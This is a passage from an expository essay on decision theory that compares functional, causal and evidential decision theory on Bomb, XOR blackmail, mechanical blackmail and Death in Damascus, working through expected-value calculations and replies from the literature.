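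Schwarz also suggests getting the benefits that FDT promises by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Similarly, a CDT agent who minds breaking a promise more than losing $1,000 will pay the driver, so she can honestly say in the desert that she will. Schwarz thinks that a CDT agent who cares about others would do well in a world like ours.

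James, another commenter on Schwarz's post, objected that this confuses goals with strategies. If we may change an agent's goals whenever her theory serves them badly, he said, we lose any standard for comparing theories. His objection is a good one against using altered goals to defend CDT in the original problem, where the agent cares only about her life and her money. It is weaker against Schwarz's explanation of why people feel they should pay, since most people do care about keeping promises.

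### Guaranteed Payoffs and the bomb

MacAskill states a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that would refute FDT if true. When an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. He thinks every plausible decision theory should agree in such cases, because the agent has no probabilities to weigh. An agent breaks the principle if she pays the driver or leaves $1,000 in a transparent box.

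Breaking it has much worse consequences in MacAskill's own example. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a live bomb, and she will slowly burn to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her to predict which box she would choose. It put a bomb in Left if and only if it predicted that she would take Right, and it errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

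CDT and EDT agents take Right and lose $100. The FDT agent sets the node for her decision procedure's output given what she has seen. If it outputs "Right", she almost certainly loses $100. If it outputs "Left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and left no bomb, so she loses nothing. She burns to death only if the predictor made a mistake. If dying is as bad for her as losing *D* dollars, the expected loss from "Left" is *D* divided by a trillion trillion. She takes Left unless *D* is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If she values her life at $1,000,000, as the hitchhiker does, her expected loss is a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar.

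FDT doesn't require anyone to value her life so little. An FDT agent who considers burning to death infinitely bad would take Right. But this doesn't answer the objection, because MacAskill could replace the death with a large finite loss and keep the rest of the story.

He also anticipates the reply that nobody should be completely certain of what she sees. The principle can be restated for agents who are almost certain. A commenter on his essay raised the more practical doubt that someone who intends to take Left and then sees the bomb has much better reason to think she was misinformed about the predictor than that she has witnessed a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. In real life this would be a good reason to take Right, but the example stipulates that she believes what she has been told.

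Among FDT agents who meet the driver, 99 in 100 reach town and pay for their own rescue. Among those who face the predictor in Bomb, only one in a trillion trillion sees a bomb, and she gives up her life for a benefit that went to the others. This difference may explain why people react so differently to the two problems.

A small change to the transparent boxes gives the same result without the fire. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing B *empty*. An FDT agent who sees an empty box sets the node for an empty box to "leave it". B is then full with probability 0.99, and when it is full she takes both boxes, because the node for a full box no longer affects the prediction. "Leave it" is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990, while "take it" is worth only $11,000, so she leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.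 FDT's calculation has the same form here as in the hitchhiker case. Someone who pays the driver on a different principle, perhaps that one should pay for benefits received, could consistently take the $1,000 here.

### Replies to Bomb

Defenders of FDT have questioned what the simulated agent in Bomb is supposed to see. If it sees no bomb, it will take Left. A real agent who then finds a bomb can infer that the predictor made a mistake. Her choice on seeing the bomb had no influence on the prediction, so FDT tells her to take Right, and the case is not a problem for FDT.

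The case works as MacAskill intends only if the simulation sees a bomb too. The commenter who drew this distinction points out that the agent then can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she cares only about herself, meaning whoever is having this experience, she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and if she is the simulation she will cease to exist whichever box she takes. The commenter was discussing Wei Dai's updateless decision theory but thinks the point applies to FDT too. An updateless agent ranks whole histories of the world without any marker for which person in them she is, so she can't be selfish in this way. The commenter grants that this may be a problem for applying the theory to humans, though not for designing artificial agents, which needn't have such selfish preferences.

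Demski defends the verdict itself in his comments on MacAskill's essay. He again measures a choice by its average payoff before any observation, here using the predictor's stated failure rate. By that measure, an agent who takes Left has made a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. Complaining about the bomb is then like criticising a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses.

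The comparison is imperfect because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent in Bomb can still save her life for $100. Demski needs to show that the agent should treat her choice as already part of the bet, and MacAskill denies that she should.

MacAskill also doubts that Demski's measure gives sensible results in ordinary cases. Suppose someone initially expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tastes both and prefers the hummus. If she judges by her initial probabilities, it seems she should still choose avocado. Demski replies that she should use those probabilities to judge policies. "Choose whichever I turn out to prefer" does better than "choose avocado whatever happens", so she takes the hummus. As with the sign at the raffle, she would do the same if she conditioned on the evidence, because nobody has predicted her choice.

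*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), an Alignment Forum post by a published decision theorist, explains the clash of intuitions differently, by treating Bomb as a version of the old question of whether to pay a blackmailer. When a predictor responds to what an agent would do in some situation, the problem starts to resemble a game against another player. A strategy for a game can require a move that hurts the agent in one unlikely branch, because being willing to make that move benefits the agent in the others. Someone who looks only at the unlikely branch will think the move is irrational.

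Demski makes a similar point more formally. If one draws Bomb as a single-player game tree, FDT recommends the strategy that does best over the whole tree. CDT recommends the strategy that is also best from each point onwards, which game theorists call subgame-optimal. This shows exactly where the two theories disagree, but not that FDT is right. Game theorists often dismiss a threat as not credible when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it, for the same reason that MacAskill would take the right-hand box.

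### Keeping a commitment to one's past self

One can also accept FDT's verdicts without calling each act rational in its own right. Suppose an agent resolves, before she meets any drivers or predictors, to do in every later situation whatever it would have been best to have bound herself to do. A causal decision theorist can approve of this resolution, since it will cause drivers to rescue her and blackmailers to leave her alone. Later, at the cash machine, she pays because she has resolved to, though she can agree with Schwarz that the rescue is settled and that paying gains her nothing.

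On this reading, she uses decision theory to work out which act would serve her best now, and a separate theory of commitment to work out which past resolutions she should keep. She doesn't need to believe that her choice affects the past, or that other versions of her benefit from it. Even the agent who takes the left-hand box is easier to understand on this reading, because she is like someone who keeps a promise after it has become ruinous, except that she made the promise to herself. Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles an earlier proposal by David Gauthier in *Morals by Agreement*, which also drew on cases like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma.

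Under his global theory, MacAskill would say that the agent has a good disposition that leads her to act wrongly when she pays. The commitment reading differs in holding that her resolution gives her a reason to pay, though not a self-interested one.

Whether anyone can make such a resolution is partly a psychological question. People sometimes get up early because they decided to the night before. Keeping a resolution in front of a live bomb is much harder. An agent who knows she would break it gains nothing by making it, since a good predictor would know too.

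Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would want to stop following CDT in future problems but go on following it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. If she first thinks of resolving to pay after the driver has judged her, the resolution can no longer cause her rescue, so she has no causal reason to make it. Under FDT, she should pay anyway, whether or not she ever resolved to. To reach that verdict, a defender of the commitment reading must say that she should honour a resolution she would have been wise to make but never made. That leaves little support for the appeal to loyalty, because she has no actual promise to keep.

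## XOR blackmail: refusing to pay

An FDT agent pays the driver when CDT and EDT agents would not. In XOR blackmail she agrees with the CDT agent that she should keep her $1,000, and only the EDT agent pays. The problem comes from Soares and Fallenstein. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, predicts what she would do on receiving a certain letter, and sends the letter only if exactly one of the following is the case:

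- the house has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter
- the house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter describes this rule, so an agent who opens it knows that one of the two is true but not which.

"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Here the statements are "she pays" and "the house has termites". In the online entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail because people don't normally use the word that way. The predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything.

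### Who gets the letter

If the predictor never makes a mistake, an agent's outcome depends on whether her house has termites and whether she would pay after receiving the letter.

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

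Someone who would pay gets the letter only when their house has no termites, and someone who would refuse gets it only when their house has them, but both kinds of people have termites equally often.

The FDT agent sets the decision node for the input "I have received the letter". Arrows run from this node to her act and to the prediction, and the prediction and the termites together determine whether the letter comes. No arrow runs from the node to the termites. If 1% of houses have them, her expected loss from "pay" is

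0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990,

and her expected loss from "refuse" is

0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000.

She refuses. The $990 difference is the $1,000 payment multiplied by the chance that the house is free of termites, so refusing is better unless termites are certain.

Levinstein and Soares get a slightly different figure in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Their equation for paying multiplies a loss of $1,001,000 by the chance of termites and a loss of $1,000 by the chance of no termites, for an expected loss of $11,000 here. This includes the $1,000 payment even when the agent has termites. But an agent who would pay doesn't get the letter in that case, so she pays nothing. Correcting the equation reduces the advantage of refusing from $1,000 to $990, so refusing is still better.

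The correction also weakens the paper's remark that refusing dominates. If the house has termites, the agent loses $1,000,000 with either output, so refusing is better only when there are none. Refusing still satisfies FDT's own notion of dominance, unlike one-boxing against a 99% accurate predictor.

The stakes were higher in Soares and Fallenstein's original version, which they called "evidential blackmail". An AI that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict its behaviour asks it for $100 million. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

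### Why an EDT agent pays

An EDT agent who has opened the letter conditions on it and on each possible act. Paying implies that her house has no termites, so she loses only $1,000, while refusing implies that it does, so she loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, and she would pay any sum below $1,000,000. The predictor can foresee this and collect from her whenever her house has no termites, which is 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who can predict an EDT agent well enough can extract money from her with "cleverly-crafted items of good news".

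Her policy about paying is no evidence about termites until the letter arrives and creates the correlation. Suppose a lamp lights up when exactly one of two tossed coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but someone who sees the lamp lit and learns that the first coin landed heads can infer that the second landed tails. Turning the first coin over by hand still wouldn't change the second.

If the EDT agent considers her policy before any letter arrives, she also calculates an expected loss of $10,990 from paying and $10,000 from refusing. She can foresee that she would pay once the letter arrived, so she would pay up to $990 in advance to bind herself to refuse, or to have someone intercept her mail.

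### Why self-knowledge doesn't help her

In the smoking lesion, the tickle defence can keep an EDT agent from choosing wrongly if she notices her own craving. Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't help with the blackmail letter. With an infallible predictor, the letter and her act together logically imply whether the house has termites, whatever she wanted beforehand. Learning more about her desires may help her predict her act, but it can't weaken that implication.

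She pays even if she already knows that she will. In that case she also knows that the house has no termites, but she still hands over $1,000 because refusing would be evidence that it has them. A rule that she must still favour an act after deciding on it therefore doesn't rule out paying. If she is instead nearly sure that she will refuse, she expects termites, so she pays because paying would be good news.

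In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT, an EDT agent refuses to pay only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero, which removes it from the options she compares. Citing a 2007 paper by Joyce, they object that EDT can hardly be the correct theory of how to choose if an agent who follows it does well only after someone else has identified the best act and convinced her that she will choose it.

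They also describe a case in which an EDT agent's beliefs about herself mislead her even though there is no predictor. She may take $1 or $100. She believes that she almost always takes the $1, and that she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has struck her brain, in which case she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Taking the $100 would therefore be evidence of a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, and her belief remains true. CDT and FDT agents would take the $100 and prove the belief false.

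### A predictor who makes mistakes

Now suppose the predictor knows for certain whether the house has termites, but is only 99% accurate about what the agent would do. The predictor can no longer guarantee that exactly one of the two statements is true, only that it sent the letter because it predicted this.

If an agent would pay, she now gets the letter when her house has no termites and the predictor is right about her (probability 0.99 × 0.99), or when it has termites and the predictor is wrong (0.01 × 0.01), for a total probability of 0.9802. Paying therefore raises her expected loss by $980.20, to $10,980.20, while refusing still leaves it at $10,000. Paying can never lower the chance of termites, so an FDT agent refuses whatever the predictor's accuracy.

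An EDT agent considers only the cases where she has received the letter. If she pays, the chance of termites is 0.0001 ÷ 0.9802, or about 0.01%, and her expected loss is about $1,102. If she refuses, there are two equally likely cases, each with a probability of 0.0099: either she has termites and the predictor was right, or she has none and the predictor was wrong. The chance of termites is therefore 50%, and her expected loss is $500,000. So she pays, and she would do so as long as the predictor was right more than about 51.3% of the time.

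The tickle defence has a better chance against a fallible predictor. If the predictor relies only on the agent's desires, and she knows those desires just as well, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. It therefore gives her none about the termites, and she refuses to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the defence is useless if the predictor foresees the act itself, including any reasoning she does after noticing her desires. But it can work if the predictor sees only what she can also see.

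### What can be said for paying

David Lewis objected that EDT endorses "an irrational policy of managing the news", and compared its followers to ostriches. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports this objection, though less strongly than their own case of John, the prisoner who pays to see more red lights. John's case doesn't require an exotic predictor, only his confidence that he will choose the same way each time. He also tampers directly with the signal that brings him bad news.

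Isaacs and Levinstein also report a general defence of EDT by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. He says a theory can be ostrich-like in several senses, and he would apply the charge only to theories that tell people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend that. The EDT agent doesn't deceive herself in XOR blackmail either, since if she pays an infallible predictor, she correctly believes that her house has no termites. But this defence doesn't explain what she gained for her $1,000. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed about the pill but still think that managing the news is a flaw in EDT.

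An EDT agent could also point out that, among people who have received the letter from an infallible predictor, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But the payers are better off because their houses had no termites to begin with. Spencer and Wells explained one-boxers' wealth in a similar way. An FDT agent rejects their explanation in Newcomb's problem but accepts this one, because the termites don't depend on her decision.

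XOR blackmail is also a fairer test of EDT than the smoking lesion, because the EDT agent's beliefs about the letter, the termites and her own behaviour can all be true.

### Two answers to "what if I had paid?"

CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but they imagine different things when they consider paying. If an agent of either kind has received the letter from an infallible predictor and knows she will refuse, she can infer that her house has termites.

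The CDT agent imagines changing only her act. She would still have received the letter and still have termites, so paying would bring her loss to $1,001,000. Her hypothetical requires an infallible predictor to have made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same fault costs CDT agents a fortune in Newcomb's problem, although it does no harm here.

The FDT agent imagines that her decision function outputs "pay". The predictor would have foreseen this and, since the house has termites, would not have sent the letter. She would still have lost $1,000,000.

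By her own account, then, refusing hasn't saved the FDT agent any money in her actual situation. With termites in the house, she loses $1,000,000 whatever her function outputs. The $990 advantage comes entirely from cases in which the house has no termites, and she can infer from the letter that hers isn't one of them. The CDT agent refuses for the simpler reason that paying would leave her $1,000 poorer.

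### Conditioning on the letter

The FDT agent's refusal therefore depends on the rule that she doesn't condition on what she observes. Suppose she set her decision node in the usual way but then conditioned on having received the letter. Setting the node to "pay" would leave only the cases without termites, where she loses $1,000, and setting it to "refuse" would leave only the cases with termites, where she loses $1,000,000. The EDT agent compares the same figures, so the FDT agent would pay too. Conditioning on the letter links her decision node to the termites, even though her graph has no arrow from one to the other.

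| Letter depends on the node | Agent conditions on the letter | Refusing compared with paying |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | $990 better |
| Yes | Yes | $999,000 worse |
| No | No | $1,000 × the chance of the letter better |
| No | Yes | $1,000 better |

The first row is FDT and the last is CDT. Someone who accepted only the calculator argument could keep her money in the hitchhiker problem, but here that leads her to pay the predictor. Someone who believes that predictions depend on her decision function, but still conditions on everything she sees, therefore has a reason to give up one of those views, though she can't tell from XOR blackmail which one.

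The table also gives a reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's diagnosis. They say EDT agents go wrong by preserving too many correlations in their hypotheticals, including merely statistical ones. But paying and termites are uncorrelated until the agent conditions on the letter, and the updateless form of EDT that MacDermott and colleagues consider also recommends refusing. So the case counts against ordinary EDT but doesn't show that an agent needs FDT's interventions or its graph of logical dependence.

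An FDT agent also has to assume that termites don't depend on her decision. If she drew an arrow from the node for her decision to the termites, so that "pay" went with a sound house and "refuse" with an infested one, she would pay. As in the smoking lesion, the stakes are so unequal that giving this graph a probability of about 0.1% would be enough to change her choice. But she has better grounds for ruling it out here than in the smoking lesion, because the graph implies that everyone who would refuse has termites, whereas in the problem only 1% of houses have them, whoever lives there.

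### Mechanical blackmail

In XOR blackmail, refusing to pay changes only the circumstances in which the letter arrives, but in a second problem from Soares and Fallenstein, it can prevent the blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares call their version "mechanical blackmail". A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, the blackmailer can't stop it, and it stops only if the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Since she doesn't want to expose herself, she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

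CDT and EDT agents who receive the demand both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. An FDT agent chooses what her decision function outputs when she receives the demand. If it outputs "pay", the agent gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", a blackmailer who predicts perfectly leaves her alone and she loses nothing, so the agent refuses.

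| | XOR blackmail | Mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| What refusing changes | When the letter comes | Whether the blackmailer runs the program |
| What the agent can't affect | Whether the house has termites | The blackmailer's possession of the information |
| CDT | Refuse | Pay |
| EDT | Pay | Pay |
| FDT | Refuse | Refuse, if the blackmailer is accurate enough |

Whether an FDT agent refuses depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. Let *e* be the probability that she wrongly predicts that someone who would refuse will pay. Refusing then costs $1,000,000*e* in expectation. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she always targets people who would pay, so paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses if *e* is below 0.1% and pays if it is above that.

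Yudkowsky and Soares give an example on each side of this threshold. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses. They say that she would pay at "0.011%", but refusing would then cost only $110. They must have meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

CDT and EDT agents would like to bind themselves to refuse before the blackmailer makes her prediction. If she were infallible, they would pay up to $1,000 to do so. But such a commitment works for a CDT agent only if the prediction causally depends on it. Soares and Fallenstein show this with "retro blackmail", which uses the larger stakes of their original problems. A researcher obtains an artificial agent's original source code and later uses it to predict whether the agent would pay $100 million to prevent a loss of $150 million. In between, the agent can modify itself to refuse.

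A CDT agent declines to modify itself because it reasons that the researcher will examine its old code, which its present choice can't affect. If the researcher predicts from that code that the agent will pay, the agent will face the demand whatever it does now, and a modification that made it refuse would cost it an extra $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the modification. An agent that considered logical dependence would expect its old code to reach the same decision about modifying itself, so it would accept the modification and the researcher would not blackmail it.

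### After the threat has arrived

Schwarz objects that someone who already faces a threat no longer has the option of avoiding blackmail. This objection applies to mechanical blackmail too. In his example, the victim could escape ruin by paying $1.

An FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer's error rate is lower than the size of the demand divided by the size of the loss. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, she refuses only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one in a million people who would refuse. With an error rate of one in a thousand, she would pay. Few real blackmailers could be accurate enough to make her risk ruin over a dollar. But Schwarz can stipulate one who is, and his question about what the victim should do in that case remains.

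Suppose the blackmailer with the 0.09% error rate comes across 10,000 FDT agents. She wrongly targets nine of them on average, and those nine refuse and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total. If all 10,000 were agents who pay, they would lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Refusing is better for the group, but Schwarz is asking what one of the nine should do. That agent could save $999,000 by paying, and doing so wouldn't cause anyone else to be blackmailed.

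Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she can't treat paying as an exception for the unlucky nine. The blackmailer predicts the output of the agent's procedure when a demand arrives, and all 10,000 agents have the same procedure. If its output were to pay in the nine's case, everyone who received a demand would pay, and the blackmailer would have targeted them all. They say an FDT agent who holds the demand wouldn't even want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because a procedure that allowed the switch would attract more blackmail.

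The victim would do best to look like someone who refuses and then pay if a threat came anyway. One of Schwarz's readers, Vic, remarked that the victim benefits if others *consider* her irrational, which she can achieve without being irrational. That works against a blackmailer who relies on reputation but fails against one who can predict what she will really do.

Soares and Fallenstein describe the refusing agent as acting as if she can't tell whether she is really facing the threat or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. Because they say "as if", their account doesn't require her to doubt that she is real, unlike dxu's reply to Schwarz. But that also makes their account less persuasive to someone who doesn't already accept FDT. If the agent knows the threat is real and cares only about what happens to her from now on, she may well ask why she should act as if she didn't know.

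## Death in Damascus: staying put

In mechanical blackmail, an FDT agent can avoid the threat by being someone who would refuse, but in Death in Damascus she dies whatever she does, and her choice affects only what she spends beforehand. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, tell the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he will come for him the next day. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo overnight, but Death finds him there and explains that he was surprised because their appointment was in Aleppo. They mention an earlier version in Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* and think the story is much older.

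In the decision problem, Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks ahead from very accurate forecasts. A person dies only if the book names the city where he will be. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent values her life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Death in this version is a perfect predictor who settled on a city yesterday and cannot change his plans.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
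|---|---|---|
| Agent stays | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent flees | $999 | −$1 |

Yudkowsky and Soares value survival at $1,000,000 and set the cost of fleeing at $1,000. They include a cost because they think most people would rather spend their last night with loved ones than on a camel. Making both amounts a thousand times larger doesn't change the percentages below.

### Why a CDT agent can't settle

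A CDT agent's choice doesn't affect where Death is, so she evaluates both options using the same probability *p* that he is in Damascus. Staying is worth $1,000(1 − *p*) and fleeing is worth $1,000*p* − $1. Since Death predicts her perfectly, *p* must also be the probability she assigns to staying.

Suppose she is 90% sure she will stay. Death is then 90% likely to be in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, and she leans towards fleeing. But she knows she acts on calculations like this one, so she should now expect to flee, and therefore expect Death in Aleppo. Once she is 90% sure of fleeing, staying is worth $900 and fleeing $99, so she leans towards staying again.

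In Newcomb's problem, shifts like this didn't matter, because taking both boxes was worth $1,000 more at every probability. Here the advantage of fleeing is $2,000*p* − $1,001, so fleeing is better only when *p* is above 50.05%. Gibbard and Harper, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, say of the doomed man: "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other."

Death doesn't have to predict perfectly for this to happen. If he is right more than 50.05% of the time, an agent who is sure she will stay prefers to flee, and one who is sure she will flee prefers to stay.

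Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways out of the loop. The agent could keep believing that she will stay even as she rides to Aleppo. She could revise her beliefs until Death arrives, or stop after some arbitrary number of revisions and act on the latest answer. Or she could look for a state of belief that further reasoning would leave unchanged. Causal decision theorists have mostly worked on the last option.

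### The deliberative equilibrium

A state of this kind is a deliberative equilibrium. The two main accounts are Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2008) and Joyce's *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012). Both build on Brian Skyrms's 1990 model of deliberation. The agent works out what each act is worth given her current beliefs. She then becomes somewhat more confident, but not certain, that she will do the acts that look better than average, adjusts her beliefs about the world to match, and calculates again.

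Joyce gives an example of a rule the agent could use to update her probabilities. She multiplies the probability of each act by its utility and divides by her current average utility. Utilities are measured from the worst possible outcome, which here means adding $1 to every payoff. If she starts out 90% sure of staying, staying is worth $101, fleeing is worth $900, and her average is $180.90. Her new probability of staying is 0.9 × 101 ÷ 180.9, or about 50.25%. A second round brings it to 50.05%, and after that it barely changes.

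The end point doesn't depend on this particular rule. The agent stops revising when the two options are worth the same:

1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000*p* − 1, so *p* = 1,001/2,000 = 0.5005.

She is then 50.05% sure that she will stay, and each option is worth $499.50 to her. She leans very slightly towards staying because the trip seems worth a dollar only if Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus.

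Joyce argues that the agent shouldn't act before reaching this point. He compares an agent who does to a blackjack player who can look at her face-down card for free but asks for another card without looking. The player can calculate the odds from what she has already seen, but she would be foolish to act on them. Similarly, when the agent finds that fleeing looks better, she gains evidence about what she will do, and so about where Death is. Joyce's principle of "Full Information" requires her to use all such freely available evidence about what her acts would cause.

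Arntzenius shows that an equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many acts and situations and the agent's rule for revising her beliefs is continuous, meaning that small changes in her beliefs produce only small changes in the revised ones. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a suitable space to itself leaves at least one point fixed. He adds that an ideally rational agent would already be in equilibrium, and the step-by-step process only helps us see that an equilibrium exists.

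### What she may do once she gets there

At the equilibrium she knows what to believe about her choice, but she hasn't made it yet. Joyce says she may stay, flee, or let a coin decide, because all three have the same expected utility. Arntzenius tentatively holds that decision theory determines only how confident she should be in each act, not which acts are rational. He admits this view is odd, but he holds it because the obvious alternative would require a device in her head that could pick an act with whatever odds she chose. People seldom have one, and someone who did would face a different problem with infinitely many more options.

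They also disagree about regret. As soon as the agent decides to stay, she has reason to think she should have fled, and vice versa. Arntzenius thinks a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decision, and that CDT needs an additional principle to prevent this. Joyce thinks foreseeable regret can be rational, and that CDT needs no addition because it already requires the agent to use all her causal evidence.

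*Cheating Death in Damascus* finds Arntzenius's position unattractive because a decision theory should guide action. Plommer (2015) also rejects the position in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, arguing that in many such cases it depends on a wrong way of calculating expected utility. Plommer tentatively defends Joyce's proposal.

Schwarz doubts that deliberating into uncertainty is always sensible. He imagines a case where Death is only 60% accurate, but Death's sister immediately kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. It seems the agent should commit to one city, although she would then wish she had chosen the other.

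### A coin that Death can predict

*Cheating Death in Damascus* also lets the agent decide by tossing a mental coin with any bias she likes. The coin is pseudo-random, meaning that Death can predict how it will land but she can't. If Death couldn't predict it either, he would no longer be a perfect predictor.

The paper says that she will want a coin that makes her stay 50.05% of the time, to match her equilibrium beliefs. If the coin made her stay 60% of the time, she would be 60% sure of staying, and the options would no longer be equal. A note in the paper says that she would then prefer to stay, but she would prefer to flee, by $599 to $400. With the matching coin, she flees just under half the time and dies every time.

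Her average payoff is therefore a loss of about 50 cents. But as *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* points out, she values her position at $499.50. The post also describes an opponent, "Average Death," against whom this figure would be correct. He knows the odds she has set but not how her coin will land, and he picks his city by a separate toss with the same odds. Even an FDT agent would toss a coin against him, with a 49.975% chance of fleeing, because he would miss about half the time.

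In Joyce's view, a CDT agent has no special reason to use the matching coin. It is the only option she wouldn't want to abandon after choosing it, but he thinks that doesn't make it any better. An agent who follows his advice may therefore stay in Damascus and keep her dollar, as an FDT agent does. The objection to his version of CDT is only that it also permits her to flee.

She can't avoid the problem by making it a habit to stay whenever her options tie. If she knew about the habit, she would expect to stay, and so would expect Death to be in Damascus. Fleeing would then look better, so her options would no longer tie and the habit wouldn't apply.

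### FDT's calculation

The FDT agent sets the decision node for the input "Death has told me he is coming tomorrow". Arrows run from this node to her act and to Death's location.

- If she sets it to "stay", she stays, Death is in Damascus, and she gets $0.
- If she sets it to "flee", she flees, Death is in Aleppo, and she gets −$1.

The FDT agent stays in Damascus. An EDT agent gets the same two figures by conditioning on each act, so this problem gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

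The second arrow makes sense even if Death doesn't run a copy of her. *Cheating Death in Damascus* notes that he might know nothing about how she thinks and just look her up in his book. If she considers the book a reliable guide to where she will be, then on the paper's account its entry depends on her decision procedure, and it lists Damascus because the procedure outputs "stay".

An FDT agent doesn't condition on her observations, but this makes no difference here, provided Death would have given her the same warning whichever city she was going to choose. She calculates $0 for staying and −$1 for fleeing whether or not she conditions on the warning. Someone persuaded by the calculator example who still conditions on everything she sees would therefore stay as well.

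### Why there is no loop

The CDT agent gets caught in a loop because her belief about what she will do determines where she expects Death to be, and she holds that expectation fixed while she compares the two cities. Whenever her belief changes, the comparison changes too.

The FDT agent also believes that Death will be wherever she goes, but she works out his location separately for each option, by supposing that her decision procedure outputs that option. Her calculation doesn't use her prior opinion about what she will do. Once she concludes that she will stay, and so that Death is in Damascus, she can repeat the calculation and get the same two figures, so she doesn't need to find an equilibrium or flip a coin.

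Her decision to stay doesn't depend on how accurate Death is, as long as he is equally accurate about people who stay and people who flee. Her chance of survival is then the same in both cities, so she does better by staying and saving the $1 the trip costs. If he were more than a tenth of a percentage point less accurate about people who flee, the trip would be worth the dollar.

She must be very confident in the arrow from her decision node to Death's location. Suppose she is 99% sure of it, and gives the other 1% to a graph in which his location merely correlates with her choice. If she expects to stay, fleeing seems to offer a 1% chance of saving a life worth $1,000, so it is worth $9 after the $1 cost of the trip, while staying is worth nothing. If she expects to flee, staying is worth $10 and fleeing is worth −$1. Whichever she expects to do, the other option again looks better. To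 stay without wavering, she must be at least 99.9% sure that Death's location depends on her decision function. This is easy in the story, where the predictor is perfect by stipulation, but someone facing a real forecaster might not be that sure.

FDT doesn't save her life either. Yudkowsky and Soares call the value of her life "a lost cause" and claim only that she can avoid wasting money. She does $1 better than someone who flees, about 50 cents better on average than someone who tosses the matching coin, and no better than a CDT agent who happens to stay.

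### Whether she would have lived in the other city

A causal decision theorist can reply that the loop reflects the agent's situation accurately. Death has an appointment in one city, nothing she does now can move him, and the other city is safe. Whether she dies in Damascus or Aleppo, she would have lived had she chosen the other city. On this view, an FDT agent who treats both cities as equally deadly ignores the fact that one is safe. The CDT agent takes that fact into account and uses all her evidence about which city it is, but the evidence leaves her almost evenly divided, so she has no strong reason to prefer either.

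Joyce considers it a strength of CDT that it permits either choice. He calls a regret warranted if it would still be appropriate once the agent knew all the relevant facts about the world. At the equilibrium, the agent thinks that regret would be warranted for choosing one city and unwarranted for choosing the other, but she doesn't know which is which. The fact that she will regret her choice therefore doesn't count decisively against either city.

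Yudkowsky and Soares say that the correct decision is "rather obvious". Joyce is wary of appeals to obviousness. Discussing a similar problem, he cites more than fifty years of psychological research in which people made predictable mistakes about choices and often kept making them after reflection.

Joyce developed his argument about regret for a problem in which the agent's choice is imperfect evidence about the facts. With a perfect predictor, she can be certain before choosing that her regret will be warranted. Joyce says that even extremely strong correlations don't change his answer. He can still insist that one of the cities would have been safe, but the agent also knows that she won't be in that city.

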